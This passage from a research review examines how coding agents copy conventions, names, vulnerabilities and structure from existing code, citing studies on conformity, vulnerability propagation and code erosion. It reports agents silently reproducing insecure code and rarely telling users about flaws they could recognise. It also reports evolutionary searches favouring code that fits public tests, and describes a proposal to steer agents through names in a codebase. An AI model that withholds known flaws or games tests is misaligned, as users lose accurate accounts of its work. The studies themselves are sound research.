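Averaging over six choices can hide conformity in one of them. If agents need one example for some choices and three for others, each curve could be steep even though the average rises gently. For identifiers, for example, agents used text 22% of the time when one file did and 82% when two did, which gives an α of about 2 and hardly any preference.

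The position of the examples might explain this, since one of the two could have been a file that agents favoured. Opus's results avoid that problem because Zhu and colleagues tested it with examples in every position. Opus does not use text identifiers by default, and it used them in none of 45 runs with one example but in 40 of 45 with two. This is the study's clearest sign of conformity, but it concerns only one agent and one choice.

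Researchers who study animal behaviour have argued over the same difficulty. They have often taken an S-shaped curve, in which individuals copy minority variants less than their share and majority variants more, as proof of conformity. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) reported simulations that produced such curves when individuals simply preferred one variant, or copied at random from a small fixed group. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* (Smaldino, Aplin and Farine, 2018) argued that neither mechanism would produce them under reasonable conditions. The *Reply* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2018) accepted some refinements but maintained its warning against inferring conformity from these curves.

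Experiments on code can avoid much of this dispute. The runs with no endpoints show any preference that exists before copying starts, which is the control that Acerbi and colleagues recommended. Moving an example from file to file shows whether agents favour a particular source. Sonnet favoured the list file, which played much the same role as the small group in the simulations.

Language models do follow majorities in other settings. In naming games, where the agents' whole purpose is to agree on a label, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that models follow the majority label in their memory and that larger models do so more strongly. Coding agents, by contrast, have a feature to deliver. On the wiki, De Marzo and colleagues found that agents copied each form roughly in proportion to how often it appeared, but kept some of their own habits. An agent on a page that used only "confirmed"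 still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. Coding agents departed from a unanimous codebase far less often, perhaps because their prompt told them to follow its conventions.

### An illustration of a non-default form in decline

A modest preference can have a large effect if agents keep copying from one another's work. Consider only the five choices for which form B was not the default. Agents adopted it 16%, 44% and 96% of the time when one, two and three local files used it. Now suppose that each agent reads three files at random from a project in which a share p of the files uses form B, then writes one new file. The expected share among the new files is:

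next share = 0.16·3p(1 − p)² + 0.44·3p²(1 − p) + 0.96·p³

Each term is the chance of finding one, two or three examples of form B, multiplied by the adoption rate for that number. The table starts with form B in 90% of files. In one version, new files replace all the old ones every round, while in the other, the old files remain and the number of files doubles.

| Share using form B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
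|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New files replace old ones | 90% | 81% | 69% | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| Old files remain | 90% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 60% |

Form B's share falls in both versions, though in the second it is still in the majority after the project has grown to 32 times its original size. By then, the number of files that use it has grown to about 21 times the original. A non-default pattern's share can therefore fall while developers come across more of it.

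This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. The adoption rates pool five choices that behaved differently, and for identifiers alone, the same calculation shows text's share growing whenever it is above about 43%. The rates also come from fixed arrangements of files, so they don't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their position, and real agents don't open files at random. Most real code stays in place for years, which makes the slower decline more realistic, but even that version leaves out reviewers, deletions and written rules.

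The decline also can begin only after one file uses the default form. When every endpoint, including those in sibling files, used the non-default form, agents followed it in 299 of 300 runs on these five choices. In a uniform project, the non-default form could last a long time, until a developer or an unusual run introduced the default.

### Function names that changed what agents built

In all these trials, the feature's purpose was already fixed, and the existing code influenced how agents wrote it. Names can also affect what agents decide to build. The research group Antimemetic AI works on this problem. In *emergent misalignment and memetic replication in multi agent codebases*, Eicher and Irgolič (2026) propose using comments, names and other meaningful text in a codebase to steer the agents that read it.

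In a 2026 experiment credited to the group, coding agents built a document management service and then extended it twice. In five of the six conditions, the researchers added a prefix to the names of the first four functions: `secure_`, `safe_`, `energetic_`, `lazy_` or `unsafe_`. The sixth condition was a control. The prompts for the two extensions were the same in every condition and didn't mention the prefix. A new agent carried out each step, so earlier steps could influence later ones only through the code. Each condition had three runs of three steps, for a total of 54 tasks.

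Agents copied the prefix into new names. For example, one that had read `secure_create_user` called a new function `secure_upload_document`. The copying usually stopped when agents started a separate section of the project with a different structure and subject. The exception was `energetic_`, which agents also used in the new section in two of three runs. Sibling files had a similarly weak influence, but here the agents were creating the new section and had no local code to follow.

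The meaning of the prefixes also affected what agents built. In all three `secure_` runs, and in none of the other 15, agents added password fields and scrambled the stored passwords with bcrypt, a standard method for protecting them, though no prompt had mentioned logging in. Agents added an elaborate system of custom errors in the `safe_` runs, and background workers that run alongside the main program in the `energetic_` runs. The measured complexity of individual functions hardly changed.

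No earlier file contained the password code, so the agents can't have copied it from the project. They read the prefix and wrote the code that usually goes with that word in software. In attractor theory, this is the constructive part of transmission, and the prefix is a factor of attraction. The name was inherited from the files, but the behaviour that came with it depended on what the model had learned in training.

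Three runs per condition are enough to support only the largest of these differences. If three of the 18 runs were going to add passwords regardless of prefix, the chance that they would be exactly the three `secure_` runs is 1 in 816, so the association is unlikely to be an accident. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody seems to have chosen password fields as the outcome in advance. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because three successes in three runs are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as low as 29%.

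The evidence on where prefixes spread is much weaker. A prefix that spread to the new section in two of three runs could have a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, and one that never spread there in three runs could still do so up to 71% of the time. The apparent difference between `energetic_` and the other prefixes may therefore be chance.

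## Vulnerable code copied into new code

An agent that closely follows existing code may reproduce its vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in repositories that differed only in the security of the existing code. Some tasks were to build small web applications under tightly controlled conditions, and others were to fill gaps in large C and C++ projects.

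### Web applications with secure, insecure or no neighbours

Sun and colleagues made 96 web tasks by combining 24 applications with four programming frameworks (in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust). In each task, an agent wrote the backend of an application, the part that runs on the server, from a description of what it should do. One application, for example, stores text templates and fills in their blanks.

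In two of the three contexts, the repository also contained up to five finished applications, called neighbours, which the new one did not depend on. Secure neighbours had protections against common vulnerabilities, such as poorly protected passwords or access to files outside the intended folder. The researchers made the insecure neighbours by removing those protections and leaving the rest of the code unchanged. The third context had no neighbours, so it shows what agents write by default.

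A run counted as a success only if the new application passed every functional test and every security test:

score = works × (no flaw of type 1) × (no flaw of type 2) × …

Each term is 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the score 0. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no neighbours. The figure for Claude Opus 5 with secure neighbours follows from the reported average.

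| Agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Each agent completed 288 runs per context, so Opus 5's loss of 2.1 points amounts to six runs. Even with the three agents pooled, the standard error of a difference between two contexts could be as large as 2.4 points. The 3.4-point loss is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is unlikely to be due to chance. In runs with a prompt to follow the existing style, using five neighbours instead of one increased both the harm from insecure code and the benefit from secure code.

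### A missing bounds check in C

The C and C++ tasks came from 20 known vulnerabilities in five open-source projects, including FFmpeg, which processes video, and OpenSC, which handles smart cards. Sun and colleagues cut out the code around each flaw and had agents rewrite it from a short description that did not mention the flaw. They also edited similar code elsewhere in each repository to make a more secure and a less secure version of the project.

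In one OpenSC task, the agent had to add two bytes to the end of a file path. A simplified secure version looks like this:

```c
if (length + 2 > MAX_LENGTH)
    return ERROR;
path[length++] = first_byte;
path[length++] = second_byte;
```

C does not stop a program from writing past the end of the space it has set aside for the path, which can overwrite other data. The first two lines are a bounds check, which returns an error if there is no room for two more bytes. Without them, the function still compiles and handles ordinary paths correctly, so everyday use does not reveal that the check is missing.

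In both versions of the project, GPT-5.6 Sol found a matching function for another kind of smart card and copied it almost exactly. In the version where that function had the check, the agent said it would apply the block "verbatim", and its new code had the check too. In the other version, the function lacked the check and so did the new code. Copying can explain the difference without assuming that the agent tends to turn secure code into insecure code.

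A C or C++ run counted as a success if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw did not crash it. All five agents had lower success rates in the less secure versions, by 25 to 49 percentage points and an average of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with a success rate of 91% in the secure versions and 42% in the less secure ones.

Sun and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the agents' greater need to read the surrounding code, since the web applications did not depend on the code around them. The choice of tasks probably also contributed. Of 804 candidate vulnerabilities that developers had fixed by changing one function, only 253 had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the repository. The researchers reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20. The 35.4-point gap therefore applies to places where an agent has a close example to copy, and the effect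 on an average edit is probably smaller.

The success rates may also overstate how good the code was, because code that compiles may not work correctly and one input tests only one way of triggering a flaw. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests of AI-written security fixes, where a fix can stop a crash without removing the bug that caused it.

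Some agents may have seen the original projects in training. In 64% of its reasoning records, GLM 5.3 wrote that it was recalling the original code. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs but had no network access. Remembering the code could have raised the success rates, but it does not explain the gap between the two contexts, because the agents had the same training in both.

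### Style instructions and security warnings

Telling agents to follow the repository's structure and style made them copy more of both secure and insecure code. In the web applications, GLM 5.3's loss with insecure neighbours rose from 4.5 to 9.0 points, while secure neighbours helped all three agents more. In the C and C++ projects, the gap widened for every agent, to between 39 and 55 points.

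Warning agents to be careful with existing code and not bring in its bugs had mixed results for the web applications. With insecure neighbours, Opus 5 returned to its rate without neighbours, GLM 5.3 partly recovered, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. All three agents also benefited less from secure neighbours with this warning than with instructions to follow the existing style. Sun and colleagues conclude that caution makes agents rely less on all existing code but doesn't help them tell secure code from insecure code.

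A general reminder to follow good security practice worked better in some respects. It substantially improved the web applications even without neighbours. With the reminder, secure neighbours added little or nothing, perhaps because the agents already included the protections those neighbours would have shown them.

In the C and C++ projects, the warning and the reminder each narrowed the gap for every agent, but it remained between 11 and 32 points. The warning worked better for the two OpenAI models, and the reminder for the other three. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every run in the secure context but only 68% of runs in the insecure one.

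### Agents' reviews and explanations of their own code

Sun and colleagues also returned to conversations in which GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had written vulnerable C or C++ code. In one copy of each conversation, they asked the agent to review its code for bugs, and in another, to explain why it had written the code that way. Agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of the reviews and cited similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of the explanations.

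Agents seldom warned the user about the flaw without being asked. Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its vulnerable runs and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

In most of these failures, therefore, the agents could recognise the flaw. But they may not have noticed it while writing, since a question about bugs prompts a search that the original task did not. Their explanations also do not establish that nearby code influenced the result, because an agent may cite that code simply because it is in the conversation. The researchers did not ask agents to explain their secure implementations, so it is unclear whether agents cite nearby code as often when they copy secure code.

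A review after each task could catch many of these flaws, but the agent would still have to fix them correctly. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on repairing six complex vulnerabilities in real software. The models seldom fixed one completely without breaking something else, and they often blocked only some of the ways an attacker could exploit the flaw. A missing bounds check should be easier to repair, so agents may do better on the flaws that Sun and colleagues studied.

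### Preference for insecure code or copying of nearby code

If agents preferred insecure code, they would copy it more often than its share of a mixed set of examples. Sun and colleagues did not vary the mix, so they did not test this directly. Their results fit indiscriminate copying better, since secure neighbours improved new code and insecure ones made it worse. Secure neighbours helped slightly more than insecure ones hurt, but this is not evidence that agents prefer secure code, because how large each effect can be depends on how often agents succeed without neighbours.

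Earlier studies of completion models, which continue code from where it stops, also found that flaws in existing code led to more flaws in new code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), GitHub Copilot's database code was vulnerable in 6 of 25 completions. This rose to 17 of 18 when the researchers added a vulnerable function above it, and fell to 0 of 18 when they added a secure one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that OpenAI's Codex models wrote worse code after reading examples with subtle bugs, and that the drop in quality was greater in larger models. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, reversed a single operator in unfinished programs. One model's pass rate fell from 54.9% to 3.1%, though it could not go back and correct the operator. *Comment Traps* (2025) found that even commented-out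 defective code made Copilot and Cursor write more defects.

The C and C++ tasks have no neutral baseline like Copilot's 6 in 25, because agents needed the surrounding project to complete them and Sun and colleagues could not define a context without related code. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's 49-point gap would be harm from insecure examples if it would have succeeded 90% of the time without similar code to read, but almost all would be benefit from secure examples if it would have succeeded only 45% of the time.

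Insecure code might also affect agents by making a project look careless. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the Codex result to training data, where more buggy code is likely to follow buggy code. A model that had learned this pattern might write worse code after reading any flaw. Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea with neighbours whose vulnerabilities could not occur in the new application. These had small and inconsistent effects, even when agents were instructed to follow the existing style.

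In another test, the researchers gave the neighbouring code only one type of flaw and counted the flaws in the new code. Flaws of the same type, especially poor password protection, became more common, while other types changed little. Agents therefore seem to copy particular insecure patterns rather than become much less careful overall.

Among human programmers, insecure snippets spread much further than secure ones mainly when the insecure version made an error go away. The C and C++ tasks could not show this advantage because the secure and insecure examples both worked in ordinary use.

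### An illustration of repeated copying

Sun and colleagues warn that each vulnerability an agent adds can become a template for the next, so that security may steadily decline. Their experiments cover only one step of this process, but GPT-5.6 Sol's results allow a rough calculation of where it could lead. Let s be the share of related code that is secure, and treat the two C and C++ contexts as s = 0 and s = 1. If the agent's success rate rises in a straight line from 42% to 91%, then:

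next share = 0.42 + 0.49s

The share stops changing when s = 0.42/(1 − 0.49), or about 82%. The table shows how the share approaches this value if new code replaces all the related code in each round.

| Secure share, starting from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All insecure | 42% | 63% | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| All secure | 91% | 87% | 84% | 83% | 83% |

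The two flows balance at this point, as in the worked example with two variants. The agent writes insecure code from secure examples 9% of the time, so the balance is at 0.42/(0.42 + 0.09), or about 82% secure. A project that starts fully secure would get worse, as Sun and colleagues fear, but only until nearly a fifth of the related code was vulnerable, and a very insecure project would improve toward the same level.

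The share of secure code settles at the same level, 82%, if old code stays in place. Mathematicians describe this case as an urn to which someone keeps adding balls, with the chance of each colour depending on the current mix. *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010) derives the same limit, a/(a + b), when the dependence is linear. But the share changes more slowly, because related code has to grow about fourfold to halve the gap. A project that began fully insecure would be only about 62% secure after growing to 16 times its original size.

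The straight line is an assumption, since Sun and colleagues measured only its two ends. If the response is curved, the process may have several shares where it can settle. *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008) notes that an urn has some chance of ending at any of its stable points. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate stayed near 42% until most examples were secure and then rose sharply, similar projects could end up near 42% or near 91%, depending on their early history.

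The same model's choices between harmless forms give some idea of the curve. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol adopted form B in 17 of 90 runs when one in three local files used it, and in 49 of 90 when two in three did. If adoption were proportional to the share of files using form B, those counts would be 30 and 60. The share of secure code would settle near 73% if agents are as slow to adopt secure code as they were to adopt form B, or near 88% if they are that slow to adopt insecure code instead.

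Differences between parts of a project could matter more. Suppose the agent always writes secure code in 42% of places, always writes insecure code in 9%, and copies whatever is nearby in the remaining 49%. The average success rates would again be 42% and 91%, but the copied places would never change, so a project that started insecure would stay 42% secure and one that started secure would stay 91% secure. The near-exact copying in the OpenSC example suggests some places behave like this.

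In all of these cases, the secure share ends up between 42% and 91%. It could fall below 42% only under conditions that the experiment did not include, such as insecure examples having a stronger effect as they accumulate. Both limits are approximate because some contexts contained a minority of the other kind of code. Each success rate also comes from only 100 runs, so the 82% figure is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

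The calculation also assumes that nobody removes insecure code before another agent copies it. Effective reviews would raise the share of secure code, but developers may not check closely. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers who use AI suggestions in their code editors and found that only 12.3% explicitly checked whether the suggested code was secure.

A better prompt could also change the result. With the general security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 68% of runs in vulnerable contexts and 100% of runs in secure ones. At those rates, the secure share would rise to 100%. But 100 successes in 100 runs are also compatible with a true failure rate of 3%, and the share would then settle at about 96%.

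## Code kept because it passes tests or scores well

Tests and scores select code only by what they measure, so a project's ordinary tests would accept the OpenSC function without its bounds check. The score in the MathWorks contests covered nearly everything the organisers cared about, but most software tests check only whether a program gives the right results. A program can pass them even if it contains duplicated code, is hard to change or overloads a shared server.

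Harmful code can become common when people keep code that passes tests or scores well, for three reasons. It may do harm that the tests or scores don't measure, so people who keep the best-scoring code also keep the harm. It may benefit whoever copies it while harming others, in which case even a complete measure of the copier's own results would favour it. Or models may tend to write such code regardless of what anyone keeps.

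Different experiments can identify each cause. If code gets worse without any selection, the cause is how the models write it. If it stops getting worse once the score includes the harm, the cause was a score that left the harm out. If a variant improves its user's results but lowers the average, it benefits that user by harming others.

### Programs extended without selection

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when no score is used to choose between versions. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight specifications, 196 in total. An agent writes a program for the first specification. Each later session starts with the existing code and a new specification, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. Later specifications add JavaScript and C++, then matching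 by code structure, then automatic fixes, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through the first version has to work around it or rewrite it.

The agents never see the tests, and their code carries over to the next specification even if it fails them. So if the code steadily gets worse, the cause must be how the agents extend it.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function f has a mass:

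mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every branch and loop. SLOC is the number of lines of code. A function's mass is its CC times the square root of its SLOC, and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with a CC of 20 and five 16-line functions, each with a CC of 4. The long function has a mass of 200 and the others have 16 each, so erosion is 200/280, or 0.71. Splitting the long function into pieces with a CC of 10 or less would reduce erosion to zero.

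The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

No agent passed every test for any problem from start to finish. The table shows eight of the 15 models. Core tests cover behaviour stated or shown in the specification. The full set adds error handling, hidden cases and all the tests from earlier specifications.

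| Model | All tests passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GLM 5.1 | 9.7% | 40.3% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

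GPT 5.5 had both the highest pass rate and the least eroded code, so passing more tests doesn't require worse structure. But pass rates can hide large differences in structure, since GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.6 passed all the tests equally often even though Kimi's code was much more eroded.

Erosion rose in 77% of the programs as agents extended them, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one program, Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight specifications. The expanded function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches. Verbosity grew mostly because the agents copied their own earlier code within the program. Duplicated structure grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by 0.3%.

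### Comparison with human repositories and better prompts

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python repositories, which averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories. It increased by a median of 0.005 between sampled commits, compared with 0.026 per specification for the agents.

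The difference in levels is large, but the comparison of growth rates is weak because a specification adds a whole feature to a small new program, whereas a commit may change a few lines of a mature one. Unlike the erosion measure, the verbosity measure uses some patterns based on wasteful code that the researchers had seen agents write, so it may also be biased against agents.

Two alternative prompts, one listing habits to avoid and the other requiring a written plan, produced better code. With the list, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The prompts mostly lowered the starting level without slowing the growth, although GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish with the list.

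GPT 5.5 also passed all the tests for only 18 specifications with the list, down from 29 with the plain prompt. A developer who chose prompts by pass rate would therefore keep the plain one and get more than twice the erosion. Problems that developers don't measure spread this way. The loss in pass rate is uncertain, though, because GPT 5.3 Codex had none and the plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run, which may make the plain prompt look better than it is.

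### What developers keep after merging

Developers can remove duplicated code that tests don't detect. In *An Empirical Study of Code Clone Genealogies in Human–AI Collaborative Development*, Sousa, Uchoa and colleagues (2026) followed cloned functions through 989 merged pull requests in six projects, about half from people and half from agents. They counted functions of at least six lines as clones if they were at least 70% similar, and traced the histories of 350 groups of clones.

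By the last pull request, 80% of the lineages that people started and 76% of those that agents started still existed. With only 50 agent lineages, the gap could easily be due to chance. Developers don't seem to have removed agents' duplicates any faster than people's.

Sousa and colleagues credited 300 of the lineages to people and 50 to agents, but this may not mean that agents duplicate code less. They credited each lineage to the pull request in which it first appeared in their sequence, so clones that already existed when the sequence began would count as the work of whoever made the first pull request. This may be why one project, marimo, accounts for 37 of the 50 agent lineages, while people are credited with nearly all the lineages in the other five projects.

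When people or agents changed these clones in lineages that people had started, they changed all the copies in the same way only about 44% of the time. A fix to one copy therefore often leaves the others unchanged, much as fixes on Stack Overflow seldom reached the software that had reused the code.

Duplicated code and complicated functions don't necessarily cause trouble soon after merging. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Developers reverted 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The reversion rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. No agent's changes needed more follow-up commits per changed line than people's did. Patterns associated with security flaws appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests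 and 4.6% of people's.

These results count against the claim that agents' code generally needs more maintenance, at least in the first three months. They don't show whether the code was harder to work with, because Kraishan counted commits to each pull request's most-changed file, not the effort they took. Dividing by size also favours agents that submit large changes. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. The data end in July 2025, before most of the growth in agents' work.

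The setting may partly explain why Kraishan's results differ from those of Orlanski and colleagues. Orlanski's agents worked alone from an empty folder, while Kraishan's worked in established projects with reviewers and existing code to follow.

### Which edits raise a score

Evolutionary coding agents mutate programs and keep the ones that score well, so they apply selection much more directly than reviewers do. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four such systems and five models on six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++.

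Another model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types:

- changing numerical settings
- refining an existing routine
- replacing an algorithm
- adding a component
- making the same computation faster
- fixing a bug
- removing code
- reorganising code
- adding or dropping an outside library

Changing settings was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to improve on the parent program. The odds of a gain were 3.58 times as high for edits involving libraries, 1.61 times for faster computation and 1.55 times for a new algorithm. If 20% of other edits improved the score, an odds ratio of 3.58 would mean that about 47% of library edits did. The library result is shaky because it is based on 104 edits, and the library label was the only one that did poorly when a human checked the model's classifications.

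Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the search goes to types of edit that are less likely to help. But changes to settings were also 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits. A system may need a new algorithm to make progress possible and many small adjustments to achieve it.

In a further test, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure fixed and let a conventional optimiser try 24 combinations of settings. This improved 22 of the programs. Of the 15 that the researchers compared with the best program from the whole run, 13 matched or beat it. On one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while an earlier program scored 0.886 after tuning. On such tasks, much of the improvement that selection adds late in a run comes from adjusting the settings of an inherited design.

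Some of the gains also depended on the particular tests. The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which the systems never saw. The researchers found that results improved on both sets of tests in 9 of 30 cases, while in another 9 they improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a higher public score. In the cases that got worse, selection had favoured code that suited the public tests but did less well on others.

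### Why deleted lines come back

Pelleriti and colleagues noticed that the models often restored code that an earlier edit had removed. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. These lines typically returned five rounds after they were deleted.

In one run, a setting called `cooling_rate` started at 0.99992. The model changed it to 0.99988, but the original line returned within five rounds. That line disappeared again four rounds later and returned five rounds after that.

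The researchers describe this pattern but did not test its cause. A likely cause is that the model sees the current program without a full record of what earlier versions tried, as in the chains of rewrites where variable names switched back and forth. Selection would not stop the cycle if both settings scored about equally well. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier rewrites deleted, which would test this explanation.

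The form of the model's answer also affects how often it restores earlier lines. On one contest problem, when DeepSeek's reasoning model submitted edits, 20% of the lines it changed were earlier lines restored with a different number in them, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

The 30% figure overstates how much code came back unchanged. The detailed method also counts lines that returned with different numbers, and changes that affect only comments or spacing. Common short lines, such as a closing brace, could also match by chance. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some increase is expected because deleted lines accumulate.

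### Stated values under the same score

A score leaves many choices open, including whether to replace an algorithm or adjust it. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 improved programs for six tasks over 15 sessions, each starting from the previous session's saved code. The researchers changed only a short statement of values in the instruction file and tested each statement in ten runs per task.

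The statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The "openness" version told the agent to prefer bold changes and maintain several approaches at once. The "conservation" version told it to take "the smallest, most-verified step" and reuse proven approaches. A third version emphasised achievement, and a fourth emphasised the good of other people. One control told the agent that it had no inherent values, and another contained unrelated text about pleasures such as birdsong and evening light.

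The table shows the average length of the final programs and their scores on data the agent had not seen. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Lines: openness | Lines: no values | Lines: conservation | Score: openness | Score: no values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a polygon | 1,771 | 949 | 395 | 571,927 | 550,220 |
| Packing circles | 1,541 | 958 | 832 | 4.85 | 3.72 |
| Matching products | 1,128 | 507 | 506 | 66.7 | 63.7 |
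| Playing 2048 | 438 | 306 | 208 | 120,805 | 126,177 |
| Fitting formulas | 2,022 | 1,053 | 890 | 4.34 | 3.32 |
| Playing SZ-Tetris | 402 | 270 | 197 | 223.0 | 200.1 |

On a common scale, a randomly chosen openness run outscored a randomly chosen conservation run about 79% of the time. The statements also changed the algorithms. In the polygon task, every conservation program built the shape from columns, while every openness program used a method that allowed freer shapes.

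These statements contain practical advice as well as values. The openness statement describes "good enough" as failure, while the conservation statement tells the agent to "bank it and stop" once it has solved the problem, so it isn't surprising that they produced programs of such different sizes. The advantage of openness persisted with Claude Sonnet but disappeared with Claude Haiku.

The extra code could be a cost that the score left out. Model-based reviewers examined the programs for two of the tasks and rated the openness programs less maintainable on average, though the ratings overlapped. Across the six tasks, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.29. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, selecting by score also changes length:

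change in length = correlation × change in score, both in standard deviations

The best of ten programs would typically score 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so it would be about 0.29 × 1.54 = 0.45 standard deviations longer than average. For the polygon task, where the correlation was 0.54, it would be 0.83 standard deviations longer, and for 2048 it would be about average length. How much extra code a developer gets by selecting for performance therefore depends on the task, and the correlation doesn't show that adding lines improves a program.

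Liang and colleagues also let agents revise their own values on the polygon task. The score differences between the groups shrank to about a third of their earlier size, as openness runs did worse and conservation runs did better. The agents made most of the value statements specific to the task and several times longer. An attractor in the agents' rewriting would produce these results, but the researchers mainly compared scores and did not test whether the texts converged.

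### Copying whoever earns more

In all these experiments, the score rewarded a program for doing its own task well. A program can also do well at the expense of others. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service. Each assistant gets more done by sending requests aggressively, but if most do so, the service slows down for all of them.

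The researchers studied this problem with three simple games and three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini). They gave a model the rules of a game, told it to be "collective" or "selfish" (or a synonym of either), and had it describe a strategy in words. The same model then translated the description into Python. The researchers discarded code that would not run but kept strategies with poor reasoning. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

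In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. A contributor in a group of four gives up one unit and gets half a unit back, while the group gains one. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back only about 0.03 units. In the second game, everyone gets a reward if at least half the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a resource that can run out.

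To simulate imitation, Willis and colleagues created 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users played four games and then each compared results with one randomly chosen user. If πᵢ and πⱼ are the payoffs of users i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

probability that i copies j = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying, and the main experiment used β = 1. A user with a payoff of 0.4 who meets one with 0.6 copies them with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%. The better-off user copies the worse-off one 45% of the time. This weak bias still matters if it persists. A combination of model and attitude that always earned 0.2 more than its rivals would spread from 1% of users to half in just under 50 generations, and the simulation ran for 2,000.

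Users copied the model and attitude but not the code. After switching, they received a new strategy from the set for that model and attitude, so the resulting behaviour depended partly on how the model interpreted "selfish".

### When imitation makes everyone worse off

The table shows the final state of the simulated populations. Welfare is the players' total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

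| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Reward above a threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users took over in large groups, and welfare collapsed in all three games. Users followed the payoff rule correctly when they copied, and the payoffs were accurate. The outcome was poor because each user's payoff left out most of their effect on other people. More complete information about their own results would not have helped, though it would help a developer who unknowingly copies code that is hard to maintain.

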